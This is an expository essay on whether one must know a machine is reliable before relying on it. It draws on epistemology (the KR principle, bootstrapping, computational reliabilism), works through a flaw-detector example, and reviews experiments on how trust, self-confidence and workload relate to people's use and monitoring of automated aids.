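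Suppose two models each answer 60 questions in 100 correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the other 40, as GPT-6.2 Astra would, and the second on only 5 per cent. The first then gives about 24 wrong answers and the second gives two, so about 72 per cent of the first model's answers are correct, compared with about 97 per cent of the second's. The two are equally accurate over all 100 questions, but a user who needs a reliability of 0.85 could rely only on the second model's answers.

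## Whether one must know that a machine is reliable before relying on it

When the inspector passes a part because the detector stayed silent, she forms a belief that the part is sound and acts on it. Whether she *knows* this is a separate question from whether it is reasonable for her to send the part out. If late deliveries cost more than a few bad parts, it may be reasonable to send out parts she does not know to be sound. Philosophers have written mostly about knowledge, and more often about eyesight and memory than about machines, but their arguments also affect what evidence she needs to act.

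### The KR principle

In 2002 the philosopher Stewart Cohen stated what he called the KR principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives the principle as the claim that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. By this principle, an inspector who has just unpacked an excellent detector, and doesn't yet know it is reliable, learns nothing from its alarms, even if they are all correct. That seems right, because for all she knows the detector is bad.

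*Reliabilists* reject KR. On William Alston's version of their view, a belief is justified if and only if its causal source is reliable enough, whether or not the believer has any opinion about that source. This explains how small children can know things by sight without having thought about how good their eyesight is. Someone who thinks that knowledge depends on evidence may also reject KR, and hold that an alarm can be good enough evidence of a flaw for an inspector who doesn't know how reliable the alarm is.

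The principle causes trouble when it applies to every source. The inspector can test the detector by comparing its results with the laboratory's, but by KR this helps only if she knows that the laboratory is reliable. She can check the laboratory by cutting castings open and looking, but then she relies on her eyes, which she can check only by touch, by asking other people or by looking again. Either the checks never end or she returns to a source she has already used. The ancient sceptics pointed out this circle, known as the problem of the criterion. We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some of its results are true, and we can know that only if we first know that some source is reliable.

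Thomas Reid tried to avoid the circularity by treating the reliability of our faculties as something we know directly through common sense. But common sense is then another source, so KR applies to it too. Crispin Wright argues instead that we are entitled to assume without evidence that perception is reliable, because otherwise no inquiry could begin. Duncan Pritchard replies that this seems to show only that the assumption is practical, and gives no reason to think it true.

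The question is easier for a flaw detector than for eyesight, because an inspector who doubts the detector can still investigate by cutting a casting open. One could therefore keep KR for instruments and exempt the senses, memory and reasoning, so that the chain of checks ends with her own eyes. This restricted principle is plausible, but it may still be too strict. Most drivers have never tested their fuel gauge, yet we would normally say they know when the tank is nearly empty. A defender of the principle can answer that drivers know such gauges are generally reliable, because they would have heard if cars were always running out of fuel unexpectedly. If so, much of what people know about the reliability of machines is second-hand.

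### Bootstrapping

Rejecting KR has an awkward result of its own, which Jonathan Vogel illustrated in 2000 with a driver called Roxanne. As Titelbaum describes the case, her fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no justification for believing that it is or that it isn't. She sees that the gauge reads "F" and believes that the tank is full. She then notes that on this occasion the gauge reads "F" and the tank is full. After doing the same on many other days, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

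Vogel calls this *bootstrapping*. Every step is reliable. Roxanne reads the dial correctly, the gauge is right about the tank, and generalising from many cases is a good way to reason. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she now knows the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank.

The inspector could do the same by scanning a hundred castings, believing the detector each time, and scoring it 100 out of 100. A detector with a broken sensor would get the same score. The detector could score badly against the laboratory's results for the same castings.

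Roxanne doesn't know whether her gauge is reliable, and her procedure doesn't change that. Some philosophers think such reasoning fails only because it can't persuade anyone who has doubts. An inspector who suspects her detector has drifted can't remove the suspicion by consulting its alarms. But Roxanne's reasoning fails even though she has no doubts about her gauge and nobody is arguing with her.

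Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick proposed that knowing something requires that one would not believe it if it were false. This condition would explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning, because she would have drawn the same conclusion about a bad gauge. But it also rules out knowledge that people ordinarily seem to have. An inspector who locked the scrap store an hour ago can surely know that the scrap is still there, although she would believe this even if a thief had taken it.

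A reliabilist can reply more simply by assessing the whole procedure instead of its steps. Suppose half the detectors on the market are right 95 per cent of the time and the rest are right half the time. Bootstrapping approves all of them, so its verdict is correct for only half. If the inspector instead tries each detector on 20 castings of known condition and approves those that get at least 17 right, she will approve about 98 per cent of the good detectors and about one in 800 of the bad ones. The reliabilist can therefore count her test, but not bootstrapping, as a reliable way to find out whether a detector is reliable.

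Vogel could object that whether Roxanne's procedure is reliable depends on how one describes it. "Believing the readings of this gauge and generalising from them" is a reliable method, because this gauge is reliable. The reliabilist needs a reason to prefer the broader description, "generalising from any gauge's own readings". One reason is that Roxanne would follow the same procedure with any gauge, since nothing she knows distinguishes this one from the others.

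Reliabilists can also limit this kind of reasoning without forbidding it. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the argument against reliabilism, and that Jonathan Weisberg's blanket rejection of such reasoning goes too far. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, is less hopeful. He argues that bootstrapping involves a more general kind of circularity, which recent attempts to accept its results do not avoid. In the factory, a sensible restriction would be to count a result in the detector's favour only if the result could have counted against the detector. A reliabilist who accepts that restriction can still say that a good detector gives the inspector knowledge about casting 12 before she knows anything about the detector's reliability.

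### Sosa's two stages and Steup's alternative

Ernest Sosa tries to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. *Animal knowledge* requires only a true belief that comes from a reliable source. *Reflective knowledge* also requires a coherent view of one's sources and how reliable they are. KR then holds only for reflective knowledge. With an excellent new detector, the inspector has animal knowledge of a flaw from the first alarm, and she gains reflective knowledge once she also understands that the detector is reliable.

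The distinction between animal and reflective knowledge explains why people are inclined to say both that Roxanne knows and that she doesn't. But Cohen and James Van Cleve object, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that it leaves knowledge of reliability as easy to get as before. Roxanne can start with animal knowledge of how much is in her tank, infer that her gauge is reliable, and fit the two together into a coherent view. She then has reflective knowledge that she reached by the same procedure.

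Steup (2019), in *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, rejects Sosa's first stage. He holds that perceptual knowledge and knowledge that perception is reliable each require the other. He argues that this apparent circularity is harmless if neither has to come first. At any given time, a person has both or neither, much as two playing cards can hold each other up although neither could stand alone.

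Steup is writing about perception, which we cannot set aside while we check it. His proposal is less helpful for a flaw detector, because the belief that the detector is reliable and the beliefs it produces can support each other just as well when the detector is useless. The inspector needs evidence from outside these beliefs, and for a machine she can usually get some. Sosa's two stages are therefore useful for machines, provided that the second draws on something other than the machine's own results.

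### Two alarms from one detector

A machine's own results can sometimes be evidence of its reliability, however. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) model an instrument that is either fully reliable or no better than a randomiser. In the factory, a fully reliable detector sounds the alarm exactly when a casting has a flaw. A useless one sounds it at random, with the same probability *a* whether or not there is a flaw. Let *h* be the probability that the casting has a flaw, and *r* the probability that the detector is reliable, before any scan. The model assumes that these two are independent. If the inspector scans the casting *n* times and the alarm sounds every time, then

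probability that the detector is reliable = *rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*aⁿ*)

Suppose *h*, *r* and *a* are all one half. After one alarm, the probability that the detector is reliable is ¼ / (¼ + ¼), which is still one half, because a useless detector was as likely to sound the alarm as a reliable one. After a second alarm on the same casting, it is ¼ / (¼ + ⅛), or two thirds. The probability that the casting has a flaw rises from one half to three quarters after the first alarm, and to five sixths after the second.

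The inspector has learned something about the detector using only the detector, but unlike Roxanne, she never assumed that the alarms were correct. After the first alarm, there was a one in four chance that the second scan would give a different result. That would have proved the detector useless, since a fully reliable one never gives conflicting results.

The result depends on the assumption that useless detectors err at random. A useless detector might instead respond to something other than flaws, such as a rough surface. Suppose it has an even chance of sounding the alarm on any given casting, but then gives the same result however often the inspector scans that casting. The second alarm was then certain to follow the first whether the detector was reliable or useless, so the probability that it is reliable stays at one half. If she thinks a useless detector is as likely to be biased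 in this way as to be random, repetition helps a little, but it can never raise the probability above two thirds:

| Alarms in a row on one casting | Useless detectors are random | Half are random, half biased | Useless detectors are biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A similar question arises about eyesight. Alvin Goldman suggested that if our vision were unreliable, it would err at random, and we would notice because it would give us many inconsistent beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that unreliable vision may be more likely to err systematically, in which case we would go on believing it was reliable. Many machine faults are systematic, because a dirty sensor or a badly set threshold tends to affect every scan of the same casting in the same way.

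Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises Bovens and Hartmann for treating unreliable sources as randomisers, and instead models such sources as biased. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that in both models an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information, and offers a third model that represents reliability and unreliability differently. This third model is closer to most real detectors, which are neither perfect nor useless.

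The choice of model affects whether an inspector should use one detector or two. Bovens and Hartmann found that a second report from the same instrument is sometimes better evidence than a report from a separate one. Suppose the inspector gives any detector one chance in ten of being reliable, and a useless one sounds the alarm at random one time in ten. If the casting was as likely to be flawed as sound, two alarms from one detector raise the probability of a flaw to 0.92, while one alarm from each of two detectors raises it to 0.82. A useless detector that seldom sounds the alarm is unlikely to do so twice in a row by chance, so the repetition suggests that the detector works. But if useless detectors are biased, the second alarm from the same detector adds nothing and the probability is only 0.68, so the inspector should use two detectors.

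Bovens and Hartmann also consider calibration, which means testing an instrument on cases whose answers are already known. Archaeologists can test a dating technique on objects with dates chiselled into them. If the detector correctly classifies five castings that the laboratory has examined, the probability that it is reliable rises from one half to about 0.97. This holds for both kinds of useless detector, as long as rough surfaces are no more common on flawed castings than on sound ones. Five scans of a single casting would be weaker evidence unless the user already knew that useless detectors err at random. The known castings should include sound ones, to catch a detector that always sounds the alarm.

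### Duede on deep-learning models

Suppose the detector now interprets its ultrasound echoes with a deep-learning model, a neural network trained on examples. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that none of the usual grounds for believing a source is reliable works for such models. He considers their track record, the grounds on which scientists trust instruments, and those on which they trust experts.

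A model's track record comes mainly from tests on data that developers held back from training. Duede objects that training can produce many models with equally good test scores that behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also common enough that even a large test will miss some kinds. Because scientists cannot see which general rules a model has learned, they can rarely tell where it will fail.

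Instruments avoid this problem in one of two ways. Some rely on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle passing through a gas frees an electron, which frees others, until the charge is large enough to measure. People can trust such a process without understanding it, as astronomers trusted telescopes before they had an adequate theory of refraction. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on principles that scientists can examine. Duede says that a deep-learning model does neither. It is a mathematical function with no direct causal link to the thing it describes, and although anyone can inspect its arithmetic, nobody knows what principles it implements.

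Experts, unlike instruments, have reasons for their claims. A physicist who cannot follow a proof may still accept the theorem on a mathematician's word because other mathematicians have examined the proof. The mathematician's good reputation is evidence that the proof exists, but cannot replace it. Duede argues that even if a model has reasons, nobody can examine them, so its reputation cannot be evidence of reasons that others have checked.

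His argument about track records is right about new conditions but too strong about familiar ones. If the foundry picks its test castings at random from the same stream it will go on sorting, the test supports an estimate of the detector's reliability on that stream, whatever is inside the detector. When a new alloy arrives, a good record is not enough for a conventional detector either. But an engineer who understands ultrasound may be able to predict that a coarse-grained alloy will scatter the echoes, whereas with a neural network the engineer may have to run the tests again. An opaque detector's reliability is therefore harder to establish, and for a narrower range of conditions, but it can still be known.

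If astronomers could establish the limits of early telescopes by trial, without a theory, it is not obvious why engineers could not do the same for a network. Duede answers that once people have found the limits of a thermometer, physics ensures that mercury will keep expanding at the same rate. A fixed network also gives the same output for the same input, but two castings that look alike to an engineer may differ in ways that affect the network's output, so it is harder to say which conditions count as the same.

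Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in believing that a model is reliable, and he concludes that this justification is of a new kind. He also thinks that opacity does not matter where scientists can verify the model's output independently. He finds it promising that researchers have begun to study models by observation and experiment, as they would study something in nature, though in 2022 he considered these methods immature.

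### Computational reliabilism

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends *computational reliabilism*, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. This does not require anyone to understand how the algorithm works internally. A reliable algorithm has a propensity to produce true outputs most of the time, so a lucky run of true outputs does not make it reliable.

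Durán identifies reliable algorithms using *reliability indicators*, which he divides into three types. The first concerns technical performance, including validation and error rates. The second concerns scientific practice, such as whether experts helped build the system and whether it incorporates accepted concepts and theories. The third is social and covers debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant communities.

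The network that classified people as criminals by their faces did well only on technical tests. When its developers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell from about 95 per cent to 48, which suggested that it had not merely memorised the photographs. But it made no use of existing knowledge about crime. Durán contrasts it with BenevolentAI, a system that was built on biomedical knowledge and helped researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists then warned that the drug could harm some patients, particularly those with weak immune systems, and the researchers largely accepted this. Durán treats such debate as part of what makes a system reliable, because the debate settles the conditions under which people can use the system's results.

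Those conditions can be quite local. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs agreed with local clinicians' judgement. Durán also describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but the model's data reflected differences in care, while physicians expected predictions that assumed the same care for everyone. A doctor who took "low risk" to mean that these patients needed less treatment would have been wrong.

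The theory is somewhat unclear about what the indicators are for. If an output is justified whenever the algorithm is in fact reliable, nobody has to know about the indicators, and an inspector with an excellent but untested detector is already justified. If she has to know about them, the theory is much closer to KR. Durán also acknowledges that he has not worked out how to weigh conflicting indicators. When deciding whether to rely on a machine, it seems best to treat the indicators as evidence of reliability, some of it much stronger than the rest.

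Another objection, from Paul Humphreys, is that a single very serious error can make us stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if it hardly changes the overall success rate. An example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software reused modules that had worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the space the software allowed for it.

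*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies by separating random errors from systematic ones. If an algorithm makes the same serious error in independent runs under similar conditions, the error is probably systematic, and someone should find out which indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing. If the error does not return, it may have been bad luck, and we can keep treating the algorithm as reliable.

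Repeating the run is useful for diagnosing a fault, but it is a poor measure of how common the fault is. A detector that always gives the same output for the same scan data will repeat its error on casting 12, even if it is right about the next 9,999 castings. Humphreys's objection also seems to combine how often a machine fails with how much harm a failure does, which should be considered separately in a decision.

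### Relying on someone else's word

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism needs a fuller account of the people who use computational systems. If the theory is to guide action, people who act on a reliable system's results must also have reasons to think it is reliable, which they can give to themselves and others.

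They also argue that the whole process that leads to a person's belief has to be reliable, including how the person interprets the output. Their example is a robot that helps police explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If its screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may think a door is certainly there, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also makes a map of radiation, but the map covers only radiation from solid objects, and gamma rays can hide alpha and beta rays. An officer who doesn't know this could conclude that a contaminated room is safe. The same robot can therefore be part of a reliable process for one officer and an unreliable one for another.

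Hardly any officer could check such a robot, which may contain the work of hundreds of developers. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent *certifiers* to test systems against recognised standards, and the rest of us to rely on their word. Certifiers would need a description of the system's main parts, the design choices behind them and the problems the developers foresee. They should also assess the training of users. The theory therefore still requires some transparency, but mostly from developers and certifiers.

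Certification seems the only realistic way for most people to know that a complicated machine is reliable. It also brings back the earlier regress, since users have to know that the certifier is reliable. Reid observed that it would be ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Schmidt and Blatt rely on public scrutiny, which can expose misconduct, and say that trust in certifying institutions is unlikely to be reasonable without that scrutiny.

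A small doubt about the certifier can matter more than the quality of its tests. Suppose again that half of all detectors are right 95 per cent of the time and the other half are right 50 per cent of the time, and that the certifier approves those that classify at least 17 of 20 known castings correctly. If it always runs the test, a certified detector has about a 99.9 per cent chance of being a good one. If it approves one detector in twenty without testing it, that chance falls to about 95 per cent. The inspector might do better to ask how the certifier audits its own work than for a longer test.

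Bovens and Hartmann describe how an honest expert's advice can make an instrument seem more reliable but its positive reports less convincing. Suppose an inspector thinks there is an even chance that her flaw detector is reliable, and that an unreliable one sounds the alarm at random 40 per cent of the time. If half of all castings have flaws, an alarm makes a flaw 78 per cent likely. An expert then explains that a cool furnace causes flaws and a hot one disturbs the detector. She now puts the probability that the detector is reliable at 0.8 if the casting has a flaw and 0.3 if it is sound. The average has risen from 0.50 to 0.55, but an alarm now makes a flaw only 76 per cent likely. This is because the detector is more likely to be unreliable when the casting is sound, which is the only time it can give a false alarm. The expert would therefore have misled her by reporting only the new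 average.

### Probability in place of knowledge

To decide whether to rely on the detector, the inspector has to compare its expected reliability with the break-even point, and for this she needs a probability. She doesn't need to know that the detector is reliable. Suppose a working detector errs once in 2,000 parts and a useless one errs half the time. The chance of its being useless that she can accept depends on what she is sorting and what else she could do:

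| Situation | Break-even reliability | Highest acceptable chance that the detector is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Parts she has no other way to sort | 0.6 | 80 per cent |
| Ordinary parts she could judge by eye | 0.85 | 30 per cent |
| Brake parts she could send to the laboratory | 0.999 | 0.1 per cent |

Someone who has no other way to sort parts can reasonably rely on a detector that she thinks is probably useless, so the more she depends on the detector, the less she has to know about it. But if the parts are for brakes, she must be 99.9 per cent sure that the detector works, and it is natural to describe someone that sure as *knowing* that it does. This may be why people feel that one must know a machine is reliable before relying on it, since they tend to think of cases where a failure would be a disaster.

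Some philosophers go further and hold that the stakes affect knowledge itself, a view they call *pragmatic encroachment*. In their standard example, you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays, so you decide not to queue on Friday to deposit a cheque. You seem to know that the bank will be open if little depends on the deposit, but if missing it would be disastrous, you seem not to know until you have checked, even though your memory is just as good. Schmidt and Blatt argue that if this view is right, then when more is at stake, a system needs a higher rate of true results to count as reliable, and its users need more elaborate reasons for thinking it reliable.

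Their practical advice does not depend on that view, since the table gives the same advice without supposing that the meaning of "know" or "reliable" changes. For brake parts, the inspector needs a better detector and must be much surer that it is not one of the useless ones. An opponent of pragmatic encroachment can accept this advice while holding that her knowledge is the same in both cases and only the consequences of being wrong have changed.

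Even for brake parts, a high probability that the detector works might be enough, without knowledge that it does. Suppose the inspector has good evidence that only one in 2,000 of the maker's detectors is useless, but nobody has tested hers. Many philosophers would deny that she knows hers works, just as they deny that someone knows a lottery ticket will lose merely because it is very unlikely to win. But the chance that hers is useless is 0.05 per cent, which is within the limit, so relying on it is reasonable. If a manager asked her to defend the decision, she could cite the figures.

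To be defensible, her probability has to come from evidence about this kind of machine under these conditions, and Roxanne's sort of evidence does not count. If she knows nothing about an untested detector or about such machines, and treats every reliability as equally likely, her average estimate is one half. That is too low for her to rely on the detector, even for the parts she cannot sort in any other way. If she relied on it anyway and it turned out to be excellent, her trust would be well placed only by luck. A single correct result on a casting of known condition would raise her estimate to two thirds, and she could then reasonably use the detector for those parts.

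## What experiments show about trust, reliability and use

The break-even point determines when the inspector should rely on her detector, but people may not act on it. Psychologists study when people do rely on machines by giving them an automated aid, asking them in a questionnaire how much they trust it, and recording how often they switch it on or accept its output. If trust led to use in any simple way, the people who reported the most trust in an aid would also use it the most.

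### A weak correlation

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependent behaviour, and described the average correlation between the two as "quite low". Patton's 2023 dissertation reviews the same question and gives detailed figures. Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of its society's annual conference, and included only studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and measured behaviour directly, as use of the automation or agreement with it. Patton excluded studies that reported only how accurately people did the task, because accuracy does not show whether they followed the aid.

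Patton's average correlation between trust and behaviour was 0.15, with individual results ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. A correlation of 1 would mean that behaviour rose exactly in step with trust, and 0 would mean that knowing one didn't help predict the other. At 0.15, differences in trust account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

The exact average is uncertain. Patton calls 0.15 a weighted average but elsewhere in the dissertation gives the average as 0.13 and 0.11. The 25 correlations that Patton lists have an unweighted average of 0.145, or 0.165 when weighted by sample size. The discrepancy makes little difference, because trust would account for less than 3 per cent of the variation whichever figure is used.

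A more serious concern is that the average may not tell us much. The 25 correlations come from only ten articles, and the five correlations from one article, by Chien and colleagues, carry half the weight. Without that article, the weighted average falls to 0.10. Three of its five correlations are for 120 people each, and these may be the same 360 people who appear in the other two. The highest of the 25 correlations, 0.71, comes from only six people, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is very wide, from about −0.24 to 0.97.

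The average also combines different kinds of behaviour. Patton's list gives plain averages of 0.13 for compliance, 0.21 for reliance and 0.07 for switching automation on. Two of the articles report both compliance and reliance, for three groups of people. In all three groups, people with more trust were slightly less likely to comply and slightly more likely to rely. These correlations are small, and most could be due to chance. But a difference is plausible, because ignoring a correct alarm can have serious consequences. Someone who doubts an alarm may therefore still act on it, so compliance may be a weak sign of trust.

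### Differences between people and changes within them

Patton's correlations compare different people, so they do not show what happens when one person comes to trust a machine more. Suppose three inspectors rate a poor detector 4, 5 and 6 out of 10 for trust, and follow it on 80, 70 and 60 per cent of parts respectively. The inspector who trusts it most follows it least because she has the best eyesight. After an upgrade, each rates the detector two points higher and follows it on a further 10 per cent of parts. All three rely on it more as their trust grows, yet the correlation across the three between trust and reliance is −1 both before and after the upgrade.

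Experiments that change an aid's reliability come closer to showing such changes. Patton found that both trust and dependent behaviour consistently rose with reliability, but too few studies reported their figures in a form that allowed a numerical comparison. In the published review, Patton and Wickens made that comparison and found that higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as behaviour. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, describes the effect on trust as about twice as large, but cites only three experiments for it.

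The slower change in behaviour could be sensible, though it may also mean that people fail to act on what they learn. If the inspector's break-even reliability is 0.85 and an upgrade raises the detector's reliability from 0.90 to 0.95, she should think better of the detector but rely on it exactly as before.

Several studies that Patton cites also report that trust mediates the effect of reliability on behaviour, meaning that trust ratings statistically account for part of that effect. This is some evidence that people use more reliable machines more because they trust them more, but it is not conclusive. The experimenters varied the machine's reliability, not trust itself, and seeing a machine succeed could raise trust and use separately.

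The evidence is stronger for the first step, from reliability to trust. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found an average correlation of 0.41 between trust and features of the automation, compared with 0.16 for features of the people using it.

### The pasteurisation plant

Some of the best-known evidence that trust governs use comes from Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), in which operators ran a simulated dairy plant that heats raw milk. They could control its pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Muir and Moray report a high positive correlation between trust and use. Operators left the pump to the controller when they trusted it and otherwise worked by hand. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function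 spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components.

Patton's list includes two correlations between trust and use from this work, each based on six people. One is the 0.71 already mentioned, from the second experiment, and the other is −0.16. The "high positive correlation" is therefore much less certain than it sounds.

In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with twelve students in Japan. The pump delivered the flow the operator asked for, delivered 10 per cent too much, or varied at random around the right amount. Its display was either accurate or wrong in one of the same two ways, which made nine versions of the plant. Each student ran every version four times. Three students let the main tank run out of control and crashed the plant, so the analysis covered the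 other nine students.

Across all the runs, trust correlated at 0.31 with the share of time that operators left the pump on automatic, and at −0.48 with the number of adjustments they made by hand. These figures look more precise than they are, because they treat 324 runs by nine people as 324 independent observations. Three of the nine operators used only manual control and another three used only the automatic controller, so those six used the same mode whatever they thought of a particular version of the pump.

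The averages also show that a display fault clearly lowered operators' trust in the pump but hardly changed how much they used it. When the display varied at random instead of being accurate, mean trust fell from 83 to 75 on a scale of 100, while the share of time on automatic fell only from about 65 to 63 per cent.

*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) also reports a replication with this plant, which the entry *Trust in automation. Part II* in FORRT's database of replications lists as a failure. Muir and Moray had found that operators' trust rested first on faith in the machine and only later on its dependability and predictability, but the replication did not find that faith came first. This disagreement is about how trust develops, so it does not settle whether trust leads to use.

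John Lee followed individual operators of a similar plant over time. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), he reports that trust, self-confidence in controlling the plant by hand and each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control together accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. But Patton lists three correlations between trust and use across 18 people for an experiment that Lee and Moray published the same year, and all three are slightly negative.

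Both results can be right, because an operator may switch to manual control when her trust drops below her self-confidence, even if she trusts the controller more than a colleague does who never uses manual control. The high percentages include the effect of the operators' biases, which corresponded to their general attitudes to automation, so they don't measure what trust alone explains. Time-series models of this type usually also draw on what the operator did a moment earlier, so some of what they explain may be habit.

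### Self-confidence and the difficulty of the task

Patton ran three experiments to find out what else makes people switch an aid on. In the first, 155 students watched trucks fill with packages and had three seconds to dispatch each full one. At the same time, they matched four-letter package codes. An aid told them when to dispatch, and was right on 13 of 15 trucks. Patton made the code-matching harder by using letters that look alike, such as O, Q and C. Accuracy on the codes fell from 93 to 81 per cent, and accuracy on the trucks fell from 63 to 57 per cent.

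Even so, the students were no more likely to turn the aid on when the work was harder. They rated the harder version as more demanding, but were about as confident that they could dispatch trucks without help as they were in the easier version. Students who never chose the aid trusted it less than the others, but those who chose it once trusted it about as much as those who chose it twice. Self-confidence was more closely related to use than trust was, and was highest among students who never used the aid and lowest among those who always did.

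Students who practised the task by hand before using the aid also chose the aid more often than those who started with it. Patton had expected the reverse, assuming that people prefer what they are used to. Perhaps the students who began without the aid noticed more clearly how it helped them, although their ratings of trust and self-confidence were no different from the other group's.

The second experiment had usable data from 50 participants, who steered a ship and had to work out which of 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships was hunting or shadowing them. An aid highlighted suspicious ships. On average, people identified the hostile ship and its behaviour correctly 26 per cent of the time without the aid and 43 per cent with it. When they could then choose on each trial whether to turn the aid on, they did so on 52 per cent of trials with five ships and 63 per cent with twenty.

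People who were worse at the task did not use the aid more often. Across participants, the correlation between accuracy without the aid and how often they chose it was 0.007. Their choice was also related only weakly, if at all, to how much the aid had improved their results. After each trial they learned whether their answer was right, but not whether a mistake was their own or the aid's, so they may have had trouble telling how much it helped.

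In the third experiment, 86 people did the same task with 2, 15 or 28 ships:

| Ships | Accuracy | Trials with the aid on | Trust | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 45% | 3.20 | 3.31 |
| 15 | 56% | 78% | about 3.3 | about 2.4 |
| 28 | 49% | 83% | 3.49 | 2.17 |

Use of the aid nearly doubled between the easiest and hardest conditions. Trust hardly changed, but people's confidence that they could manage alone did. Overall, use had a correlation of 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. When Patton put all the measures into one statistical model, the number of ships and self-confidence each helped predict use, but trust no longer did so reliably.

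Trust minus self-confidence roughly measures how much better a person expects to do with the aid than without it, which is close to what Castelfranchi and Falcone call weak dependence. But it accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in use, hardly more than the 8 per cent that self-confidence accounts for alone. In all three experiments, Patton asked for these ratings after people had chosen. This avoided drawing attention to trust before the choice, but people who had ignored the aid may then have rated it lower to justify ignoring it.

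Other evidence on self-confidence is mixed. Patton reports that Wiczorek and Meyer found in 2019 that trust, but not self-confidence, affected whether people relied on an aid that was always present. Patton suggests that deciding to switch an aid on may differ from deciding whether to accept its output. A person who has switched the aid on has already decided that help is worth having, so self-confidence may have had most of its effect by then.

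Patton predicts that the same factors will affect students' use of ChatGPT to cheat. A student would be more likely to hand in the chatbot's work if she doubted that she could write a good essay and thought it could. Patton did not test this, and a low opinion of AI does not always prevent its use, since the student in Pal and colleagues' interviews used it for mathematics despite having one.

### Workload and the cost of taking over

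When people already have an aid, they often use it more as their workload rises. Patton cites four studies that found this and two that found the opposite. Trust does not seem to change consistently with workload. In one study, trust and compliance were higher when workload was high, but reliance was highest when workload was low. In another, workload affected neither trust nor reliance.

It is also unclear whether a heavier workload strengthens or weakens the link between trust and use. According to Short, Ku and colleagues found in 2025 that trust predicted dependent behaviour better when workload was low. In Patton's third experiment, however, the correlation between trust and use was −0.21 with two ships, which could be chance, and 0.31 with 28 ships.

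Both patterns are possible if people compare the aid with their alternative. Trust makes little difference when a task is so easy that few people need help, or so hard that almost everyone uses the aid because nobody can cope alone. It should matter most in between, where some people's estimates of the aid fall above their break-even point and other people's fall below it. Whether a heavier load strengthens or weakens the correlation would then depend on how hard the task was to begin with. This is a conjecture about these two studies, but an experiment with enough levels of difficulty could test it.

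Few experiments state the costs exactly. One that does is by Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*. Participants supervised a simulated robot that picked objects off shelves. If they let it try, they scored 3 points when it succeeded and lost 4 when it failed. If they interrupted and did the job themselves, they scored nothing. When the probability of success is *p*, letting the robot try is better on average if

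3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0

that is, if *p* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Most participants were more likely to interrupt when their trust was low, particularly when obstacles made the robot's task harder.

Mangalindan and colleagues treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and inferred it partly from whether the person interrupted. A model built this way is likely to associate low trust with interrupting. The inferred levels agreed with the participants' own ratings, which makes the result more convincing, but an independent measure of trust would have provided stronger evidence.

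### Trust and checking

How often people check a machine may reveal more about their trust than how often they use it. Patton reports an average correlation of −0.14 between trust and monitoring, or −0.31 without one study in which people had to click to see more information. Patton excluded that study from the second average because clicking and reading take more effort than a glance. By the second figure, people who trust a machine more tend to check it less, and trust accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in monitoring.

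That relationship is stronger than the one between trust and use, but there is even less evidence for it. The −0.31 is an average of three correlations from two articles, one with 35 people and the other, by Muir and Moray, with six. Other studies also found a negative relationship. John Lee found that operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people who trusted an aid more because of its performance looked at it less often. Trust based on the aid's process or purpose showed no such relationship.

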